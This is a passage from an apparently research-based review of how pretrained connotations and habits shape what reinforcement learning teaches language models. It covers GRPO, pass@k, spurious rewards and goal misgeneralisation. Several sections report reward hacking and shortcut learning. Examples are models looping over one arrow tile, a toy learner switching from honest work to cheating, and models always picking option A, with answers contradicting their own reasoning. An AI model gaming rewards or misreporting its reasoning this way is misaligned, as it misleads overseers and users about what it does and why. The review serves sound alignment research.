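- Repeating problems helped. With groups of four and a fixed number of groups, 6 of 10 runs learned the switch when they saw each problem once, and all 10 did when they saw each problem 32 times. The improvement also appeared on problems that the runs had not practised.
- Starting over hurt. When the researchers split one budget into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 attempts succeeded at least once, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run.
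- Failure did little lasting damage. When runs that had not learned the switch simply continued, 21 of 30 eventually did.

Other changes to the recipe raised the threshold. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups, and either a KL penalty with β = 1 or division by the standard deviation required about one and a half times as many. The KL penalty had a milder effect than the two-option formula suggests, and the result for division conflicts with the calculation for very large groups. The optimizer in the main recipe already rescales its updates, which may cancel the benefit of dividing. Idealised learners help explain why rare options are learned slowly, but they poorly predict the effect of any particular setting.

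### How far the result extends

Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, the largest size tested, but the jump from there to a chatbot is far bigger. The prior was also an association between tools and their uses. A hammer is not unpleasant, and each alternative tool was the normal choice for some other obstacle. A strong dislike of mold might reduce the chance of choosing mold in the same way, or it might affect learning in some other way that the experiment could not detect.

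The test of OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters, involved no reward training. It described the games in ordinary English and measured the model's choices at single decisions. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74% for rules with a strong one. Across the nine rules, the rank correlation between prior strength and switching was −0.97. Part of this pattern existed before any failure, when the model was already less likely to pick the alternative for rules with a strong prior. OLMo won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so it wasn't ready for reward training.

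Other groups have trained larger pretrained models against existing habits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO with groups of four. The models moved around small text grids, with no goal in the prompt. In one game, a boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions ended at about 22 points. Completing laps would have earned about 50, but training never sampled that strategy. In another game, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed a similar outcome but did not prevent it.

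Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, which lets them find a nearby reward so quickly that they stop exploring. That fits the count of successful groups, since training can't reinforce a strategy that the models never try. But the models scored close to the minimum before training, which casts doubt on their initial competence. The study also has no comparison with agents that lack pretraining, which might fall into the same loop.

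One of their games is more relevant to the question of meaning. The agent has to reach a goal on an island surrounded by water, and most of the trained models learned to head for the water. The researchers suggest that the models mistook water for the goal because both end the game, and that they favored ending early because every step costs a point. One 14-billion-parameter run did learn to reach the goal. Evidently, water's usual association with danger wasn't strong enough to keep most of the models away from it. But the experiment had no version with the water and goal symbols swapped, so it can't show whether that association slowed the learning at all.

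There is also evidence of a partial reversal. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used rewards to train pretrained Gemma2 models on decision tasks. The models tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the prompt, and training weakened this habit but did not remove it. In the two-billion-parameter model, the range of actions tried was narrower than at the start after 10,000 updates but 12% wider after 30,000, so stopping at 10,000 would have suggested the opposite effect.

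In larger models, an opposing habit has slowed learning without stopping it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written rules and then rewarded it for breaking one. Halfway through the reward training, the rule-trained models broke the rule in 60% of test cases and the original model in 82%, but by the end the rates were about equal. Training on the same rules without the relevant one slowed learning about as much, so the resistance did not come from a specific conflict between the rule and the reward.

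### A test with gold and mold

No published experiment appears to have trained a large pretrained model on objects with strong connotations and rewarded each object in turn. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of this design.

| Experiment | Large pretrained model | Trained with rewards | Meaning of the objects | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' emoji maze | Yes | Yes | Close to neutral | Yes |
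| Austin and colleagues | Yes | No, prompt only | Strongly good or bad | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No, correct answers | Familiar, such as lava | Yes, through opposite rules |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Yes | Yes | Familiar, such as water | No |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | No | Yes | Functional only | In some games |

Such an experiment would need the exact probability that the untrained model chooses each tile, read from its output as in Schulz's work, because counting choices gives little information when the preference is strong. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models prompted to choose between "Cooperate" and "Defect" cooperated at or near 100% of the time, whatever the payoffs, but played a noisy mixture when the labels became "Circle" and "Square". Seeing 100 cooperative choices out of 100 would be unsurprising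 whether the chance of defecting was 1% or 0.001%, but the two-option learner with *D* = 1 takes about 54 steps to reach even odds from 1% and about 50,000 from 0.001%.

If the starting probability is known, an experiment can also test whether a connotation affects learning in any other way. Suppose a model picks mold over gold 1% of the time. The experimenter could find a pair of neutral words for which the same model picks one word 1% of the time, or create such a pair by fine-tuning, as Clay and colleagues did with target phrases in several OLMo and Qwen models. One copy of the model would then be rewarded for picking mold and another for picking the less likely neutral word, so both would start from the same probability. If they learn at the same speed, mold's unpleasantness matters only because it makes early successes rare, and hints or a larger training budget should be enough to overcome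 it. If the copy rewarded for picking mold learns more slowly, something about the word's meaning also hinders learning directly.

A comparison between gold and mold would need at least ten runs in each role. In the key-and-hammer game, models trained near the threshold learned the switch either almost everywhere or not at all, depending on chance, which is why the researchers used ten base models per condition.

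## Does reinforcement learning in large pretrained models amplify or add?

Most research on what reinforcement learning changes in pretrained language models concerns mathematics and programming, not objects in a maze. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes existing abilities more reliable or also adds new ones. Their experiments measure skills and habits, so the results bear on a model's objectives only by analogy.

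The analogy is imperfect because a proof technique may be beyond a model's reach, whereas a model that can play the maze gives nearly every legal move some probability, almost always including a step onto a mold tile. A complete reversal from gold to mold would therefore count in this debate as amplifying a rare behaviour, though someone asking what the model prefers would call it overwriting.

### One format out of several

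Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually don't know which habits a model could have learned from it. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues therefore pretrained models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in program code, and each collection has its own recognisable conventions. Those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, mostly PPO (a close relative of GRPO), to reward correct answers to GSM8K problems. They counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers.

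A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a format learned in pretraining even if it wasn't the model's most common format at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM's. When the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining was doubled, the starting shares were similar, but the model ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Its accuracy fell, even though the TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate before reinforcement learning.

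The 1-billion-parameter model settled on English, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in English. Neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted which format reinforcement learning would amplify. If connotations behave similarly, how often a model picks gold before training may not be enough to predict what it picks afterwards.

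### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models solve any problems that their base models cannot. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

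This measure can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 30%. But pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because the model usually solved the second problem within 256 attempts before training and now never solves it.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in pretrained models of several sizes, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

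Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read the reasoning behind its rare successes. They checked 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same low perplexity as the base model's own most typical solutions. The perplexity test covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@*k* curves.

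By contrast, a Qwen model trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. The base model evidently had the capacity to learn more, but reward training could work only with the attempts the model made itself.

In the maze, the narrowing may matter more than the limit. A model rewarded for gold could lose its remaining chance of trying mold, and a later reward for mold would then take much longer to have any effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied, did not restore the lost coverage in Yue and colleagues' models. It is not known whether the same would happen with a choice between two tiles.

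### Rewards from coin tosses

If reward mainly brings out what a model already does, even a poor reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and deciding each reward by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

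Much of the improvement came from the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before reward training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the others. Under the spurious rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

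The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. It used code in 92% of its answers, but was right 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Rewards for correct answers made it use code less often, and across the rewards that had this effect, about 94% of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. Useful rewards can therefore change a model's dominant habit, at least when the alternative already appears in 8% of its answers.

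Random rewards cancel out on average, so it is less obvious why they would favour any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of PPO and GRPO that stops updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 5% can be pushed down to 4% or up to 6%. A token at 85% can be pushed down to 68%, but its upper limit would be 102%, so clipping never stops the upward pushes. Tokens that were already likely therefore gain on balance. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, although single runs still drifted up or down by chance.

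Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards improve Qwen models. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two rival accounts. One is contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The other account is that strong models improve under random rewards whatever their family, and that the clipping bias is too small to explain the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions how much information such updates carry, because it finds that clipped training with random rewards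 mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of questions, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the training prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This is hard to explain by memorisation, because the training prompts contained no problem to remember. The instruction itself must have brought out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthened. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

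On all these accounts, large improvements can come from what the model learned in pretraining. In a maze experiment that rewards gold, a model that already favored gold could likewise improve because of that preference. The random-reward control described earlier would help detect this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested how far such results depend on the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles, and used pass@*k* before training to judge how well each model already fitted each task. By this measure, Qwen was strong in mathematics but Llama was not. Both were strong on the "Operation" puzzles, from a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge, and weak on the SynLogic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent.

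| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards helped mostly on tasks the model was already suited to, while correct rewards helped everywhere. Contamination can't explain the Operation results, because neither model could complete any of those puzzles from a partial prompt. The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by almost nine points, and incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores on another set of puzzles that Wu and colleagues classed as familiar.

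In another experiment, which is relevant to punishment tiles, they trained models only on failed attempts, so that updates could discourage answers but never directly encourage one. On MATH-500, Qwen reached 68.7%, almost as high as with the full signal. On SynLogic it stayed at 1.5%, while training only on successes raised it to 24.8%. Discouraging wrong answers helps if the model's next choice is likely to be right. By analogy, punishing gold might be enough to make a model choose mold on a board with only those two tiles, but on a board with ten tiles the model might just move to the next most pleasant one.

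### Longer training and new procedures

Some evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from longer training. ProRL (2025), a method from the chip company NVIDIA, continued reward training of a small Qwen model for far more steps than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that this lastingly expanded the model's abilities on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but that performance plateaued on others. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall. The company's next method, BroRL, samples more attempts.

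In an ordinary pretrained model, a new procedure is hard to tell from an old one that the model almost never used. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace short strings with single letters, so "ae" might become "c" and "bc" might become "a". The pretraining data contained only single-rule steps. In reward training, the model had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and applying one rule per step would have exceeded that limit on the harder problems.

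Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reward training, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and were more common than single steps by about 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have shown only amplification.

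Copying its own successful attempts did not work as well for the model. It then also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in a successful attempt. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. If *n* of *G* attempts succeed, and a feature appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, GRPO strengthens the feature in proportion to

*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*).

The formula applies to any feature of an attempt, whether or not it caused the success, so a general habit of choosing pleasant-sounding tiles would grow if those tiles gave reward on most boards.

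Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for a pretrained model. Training Qwen3-4B with rewards for simplifying logic circuits let it find, within 16 attempts, valid compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts beforehand.

Whether these shortcuts are new depends on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. Hardly anything could meet that standard, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) instead asks whether complete solutions appear within a practical number of attempts, and whether the model can perform each step in isolation. If both are true, reward amplifies solutions the model already produces. If the model can perform the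 steps but rarely completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks the steps, it probably needs other training first.

In Qu's experiments with three small models that had mastered every step, reward training achieved nothing when the models never sampled a complete solution, but it worked well after a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps. This agrees with the count of successful groups in the key-and-hammer game. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within reach. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports examples that models fail to learn even though some attempts earn the reward.

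Some evidence from inside the network also points to addition. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning at the start of reward training and a clear one at the end. The researchers conclude that training built them from scratch. But a feature can be inactive because the model never had a use for it, in which case training would be closer to recruiting the feature than adding it.

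Reward training can combine familiar parts into behavior the base model almost never produced, and this is the most relevant point for goals. A model already knows what mold is and how to approach a tile, so seeking mold is at most a new combination. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that reward training couldn't produce such a goal. They also don't show that the training would produce a stable preference, because a model can solve a puzzle by a new route without wanting anything different.

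### Changes in the words themselves

The research on reasoning rarely examines what happens to the meaning of individual words, but an older type of experiment does. *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Dan and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that play text adventures and household tidying games. In each agent, a language model turns the game's text into vectors, and a separate network uses them to choose an action. The main language models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are pretrained but far smaller than a modern chatbot.

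Each agent had two versions, one with the language model frozen, so that rewards trained only the network that chose the actions, and one in which rewards trained both. The agents with frozen language models learned faster and reached higher scores. The frozen models' knowledge of words was most useful in games with unfamiliar vocabulary. In those games, the agent with a frozen RoBERTa scored 0.53 out of 1, while an agent whose text encoder carried no meaning scored 0.15, down from 0.58 with familiar vocabulary.

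Reward training also moved words relative to one another. In the adventure game *Zork 1*, "bloody axe" shifted towards "kitchen" because they occur close together in a part of the game that earns points. "Egg" and "nest", which also occur together there, moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. Gruppi and colleagues call this semantic degeneration. When they paraphrased the game's descriptions or swapped in synonyms, the agent with the retrained model scored lower, while the one with the frozen model did about as well as before.

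This is direct evidence that reward training can alter a word's learned associations. The training changed which words seem related, but that doesn't establish that "bloody axe" became more pleasant. A two-dimensional plot illustrates the change, and such plots can distort distances. The experiment also had no agent that read the same game text with its rewards shuffled, so repeated exposure to the two terms together might have been enough to cause the change. The low scores may also have occurred because the action network had to learn from vectors that kept changing.

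It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a large GRPO-trained model, which chooses its moves by writing text and has no separate action network. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, preference training moved a favoured word only modestly along the value axis. An experiment with gold and mold could include Gruppi and colleagues' rewording test. If the trained model still seeks the mold tile when the prompt calls it "mildew", training has probably attached the reward to the meaning and not just the word.

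### When two options pay the same

The experiments do not show what happens when two behaviours earn the same reward. Researchers at Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reward training shapes the result, examined this with a toy softmax learner like the one used earlier to calculate learning times. In this model, an option that earns more reward than average is reinforced faster the more likely it already is.

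Suppose options *a* and *b* both give reward *R*, and every other option gives less. The log of the ratio of *a*'s probability to *b*'s, ln(*p*ₐ/*p*_b), changes at the rate (*p*ₐ − *p*_b)(*R* − average reward). If *a* starts out more likely, this rate stays positive, so the ratio keeps growing even though both options give the same reward.

The effect can be large. Suppose a tile named "gold" and a tile named "chair" pay the same, and the learner at first reaches gold in 6% of attempts, the chair in 4% and neither in 90%. Following the equation from there gives these shares:

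| Attempts that earn the reward | Gold | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 90% | 73% | 17% |
| 99% | 91% | 8% |

The ratio of gold to chair grows from 1.5 to about 12. A small difference in connotation could therefore become a strong preference that the reward did not specify.

The proof covers smooth, continuous learning. Geodesic's researchers also simulated learning from small batches of attempts, where luck matters too. When the two options started out equally likely, some runs ended up mostly at one and some mostly at the other. The spread was wider with smaller batches and larger updates.

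They also simulated a task with unequal rewards. The honest method gave an average reward of 0.8, because the learner did not always succeed at it, and cheating gave 1. When cheating was rare enough at the start, the learner settled on the honest method first. With enough further training it switched to cheating, consistent with the earlier proof that such a learner always ends up at the option with the highest reward.

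The same equations apply if the options are motives instead of actions. Two motives that lead to identical behaviour in training earn identical rewards, so the one that started stronger increases its lead, and the scores look the same whichever motive that is.

Geodesic's researchers say plainly that the toy model doesn't prove their conjecture that large language models learn this way. They point to work by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who used fine-tuning to build models with a known mixture of behaviours and saw similar dynamics under reward training, but those models were artificial too. *Echo Chamber* partly tests the conjecture on pretrained models. The run that settled on the more common but less accurate format resembles the toy model's early phase, in which a high starting probability can outweigh a lower reward. The 1-billion-parameter model that settled on its rarest format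 fits the toy model less easily. The toy model keeps every option separate and every reward fixed, whereas in a real network options share weights and their success rates change during training.

### Existing characters and new strategies

Some researchers apply the contrast between amplifying and adding to a model's whole character. Pretraining on text by many people teaches a model to write like a rude person, a careful one or an honest one. On this view, light reward training mostly selects among these personas, making the careful writer more likely without erasing the rude one. Heavy training continues to reinforce whatever earns reward, including strategies no human writer would use, and the model eventually stops resembling any persona from its pretraining.

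The main evidence for the second half of the argument is that a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read under heavy training. If training only chose among human-like writers, the reasoning should stay readable. This evidence is suggestive, but unreadable reasoning could be ordinary reasoning in a compressed form, like the shortcuts in the artificial language of Abdulsalam and colleagues, and it doesn't show that the model's aims have changed. *Echo Chamber* and the Python habit in Qwen support the first half if a style of solution behaves like a persona, which those experiments didn't test.

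The argument also lacks a way to measure how heavy training is. The number of steps is a poor measure, because a thousand steps on problems the model never solves may change almost nothing. The distance between the trained and untrained models' probabilities, which the KL penalty uses, would be more informative. A researcher training a model in a maze could save copies at increasing distances from the untrained model and test each one with renamed tiles and without the scoring rule. If the argument is right, the early copies should seek mold only in settings where a familiar kind of player would, and the later copies should seek it in other settings too.

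## Which goal does the agent carry into new situations?

Suppose every training board has gold on the left and mold on the right, and the designer rewards gold. An agent that seeks gold and an agent that always goes left make the same moves and earn the same rewards. They would act differently only on a board with gold on the right, which training never included. The reward is compatible with both goals, as it is in CoinRun, where the coin is at the end of every level. The agent's biases therefore determine which goal it learns.

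*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as selecting "cognitive patterns" by the behaviour they cause. On these boards, reward can strengthen both a pattern that responds to gold and one that responds to the left side. The agent's behaviour on a new board depends on which pattern is stronger.

### Two cues and one reward

A simple learner shows how a connotation could tip the balance. Let it have one weight for the word and one for the side:

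log-odds of the rewarded tile in training = *w*(word) + *w*(side)

Both cues point to the rewarded tile on every training board, so a policy gradient update raises both weights equally, provided the learner picks up both cues equally fast. On a test board with the rewarded tile on the right, the cues conflict and the log-odds become *w*(word) − *w*(side).

Suppose the word weight starts at +1 when gold is the rewarded tile and at −1 when mold is. At +1, the learner picks gold 73% of the time when the two tiles are equally placed. The side weight starts at zero, and training continues until the learner picks the rewarded tile 99% of the time. The table shows how often it then picks the same tile on the test board.

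| Rewarded tile, always on the left in training | Both cues learned equally fast | Word learned three times faster | Side learned three times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 73% | 94% | 31% |
| Mold | 27% | 86% | 2% |

With equal speeds, the learner chooses gold on 73% of test boards whichever tile earned the reward, the same rate as before training. Rewarding mold also teaches the learner more about the side, because the word initially favors gold and the side weight must grow more to partly offset this. Given two neutral tiles, the learner rewarded for gold would go left 86% of the time, and the one rewarded for mold would do so 94% of the time.

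A connotation can therefore matter by affecting the starting weight, and perhaps also the speed of learning. The starting weight is easy to measure before training. Most of the relevant experiments are about the speed of learning, which is harder to measure.

Two theoretical results relate the trained policy to the starting one, but neither shows that a model which liked gold must end up seeking gold. With a KL penalty, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds, as the general formula in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) implies. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the optimal policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one. Geodesic's toy learner, which widened a small lead between equally rewarded options, evidently doesn't meet those conditions. On the training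 boards the two goals produce identical outputs, so the KL divergence measured there is the same for both. The agent's behaviour on other boards depends on how the network's shared weights generalise.

### Features that are easy to extract

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with a pretrained language model trained on rewards. They used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to continue film reviews. In one task, the prompt contained a rating out of ten. The model earned reward for a positive continuation if the rating was above six, and for a negative one otherwise. Some prompts also had the word "review" before the rating. The high rating was the target feature and the word "review" was the spurious one.

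The researchers varied *p*, the share of training prompts with only the spurious feature, and split the rest evenly between prompts with both the spurious and target features and prompts with neither. Prompts with only the target feature appeared only in testing.

A feature's extractability is how easily a learner can detect it from the model's representations. Cruz and colleagues measured it by minimum description length (MDL). They trained a classifier to detect the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels and the classifier to someone who had the inputs. A classifier that becomes accurate after a few examples needs few bits, so a low MDL means high extractability. They then compared the two features:

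relative extractability of the target = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

When *p* was zero, nothing in training separated the features. Across the tasks, the model earned more reward on test prompts containing only one feature when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Counterexamples helped, but the model needed more of them when the target was harder to extract. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, *p* had to reach 1%, 5% and 50% before the model did well on prompts with only the spurious feature.

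In most tasks, the counterexamples did not reliably improve performance on prompts with only the target feature. They showed the model that the word "review" was not enough, but never that a high rating was enough by itself. Similarly, maze boards with a neutral tile on the left and no reward would show an agent that going left isn't always rewarded, but not that gold is rewarded when it is on the right.

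The researchers discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one pair of features at a time. The tasks used to calculate the correlation also differ in other ways. The result is decent evidence that extractability matters in a small model, but weaker evidence of how much it matters.

Extractability and connotation are different. A model can presumably detect "mold" as easily as "gold", although it associates the two words with opposite qualities. But connotation adds another candidate goal, "go to the pleasant tile". If pleasantness is easy to extract, as the valence directions in larger models suggest, a reward for gold might teach the model to seek pleasant things in general. Testing the trained model on "diamond" and "rotten" would help check this.

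Pretraining affects which features a model relies on, as well as which ones it can detect. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on labelled examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Models with little pretraining already represented the grammatical features but still favoured the superficial rule. The experiment used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but it suggests that measuring only how easily features can be extracted from a model could miss part of its prior.

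### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) provide a closer parallel to "gold on the left" in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and used GRPO to train pretrained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. In the biased version, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn every reward either by solving the problems or by always picking A.

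On test questions with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled answers. Llama-3.1-8B also learned the shortcut, and its accuracy dropped from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Capability may therefore protect a model from learning the shortcut, but size alone doesn't predict which models will learn it.

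Some models could still solve the problem but gave an answer that didn't match their solution. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, the answer given as option D, but then chose A. A language model judge found such mismatches in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, though a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found them in only 19%.

The position habit could also override a very strong connotation. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money "by killing people" and "through honest work". Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 4% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. The biased training raised the option A figure to 84% and left the option B figure at zero. The model's aversion to killing no longer determined its answer, though it had not come to prefer killing. The test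 used a single prompt, sampled 50 times for each arrangement, and the effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-3B and close to zero in most of the larger models.

The training schedule may have made the shortcut of picking A unusually easy to learn. In the first stage, the models had to answer with only a letter, and picking A is far easier for a small model than solving a word problem without writing out any reasoning. Gold and left are both easy to find on a small board, so neither should have as large an advantage over the other.

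### One coloured shape after another

The most systematic study of the lasting effects of an earlier goal involves no language. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained image-processing networks from random weights to reach coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent earned +1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents then had an equally long second stage of training with a different goal. The first stage is only an analogue of pretraining, because these agents learned their initial preferences from rewards, not text.

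Each goal had one of three colours and one of four shapes. The main analysis covered 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with an unrewarded distractor object in at least some of their mazes. After training, Brown and Young tested every agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

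The agents had orderly preferences between objects, although nothing in training required this. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

A red cross is both red and a cross, so reward alone can't determine which feature the agent will pursue. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses of any colour, while the one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Across agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, as earlier work on such networks would predict. Black mattered least, probably because the maze walls were also black.

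The second stage of training added to the preferences from the first without erasing them. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

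### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Animal learning has a well-known equivalent. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. If *V* is how strongly a cue predicts an outcome such as food, then on each trial

Δ*V*(cue) = α × β × (λ − total *V* of all cues present).

Here α is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate for the outcome and λ is the maximum total *V* that the outcome can support. Suppose a light already predicts food perfectly, so its *V* equals λ. If the experimenter then adds a tone, the bracket is zero and the animal learns nothing about the tone, which psychologists call blocking. If both cues are new and the light is three times as noticeable, the light ends up with three quarters of the total *V* and the tone with one quarter. This is called overshadowing.

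The learner with word and side weights shows a similar effect. The side weight has less to account for with gold, whose word weight starts high, than with mold, whose word weight starts low.

Brown and Young's own method, latent policy gradients, resembles this rule. They give each object a value *v*, the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. The predicted chance of reaching the object instead of nothing is 1/(1 + *e*^−*v*). They then simulate reward training on these few values instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. A term of strength τ rewards some randomness, which stops the goal's value from growing beyond 1/τ. With no distractor, a completed stage of training changes the value of any feature or object *x* by

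(1/τ − *v*(goal)) × similarity(*x*, goal) / similarity(goal, goal).

The first bracket has the same role as surprise in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Brown and Young fitted the similarities to the agents' choices. The similarities capture how readily the network learns each feature and how often it confuses one feature with another.

Their fitted numbers allow a worked example. If all values start at zero, the formula gives these results:

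| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

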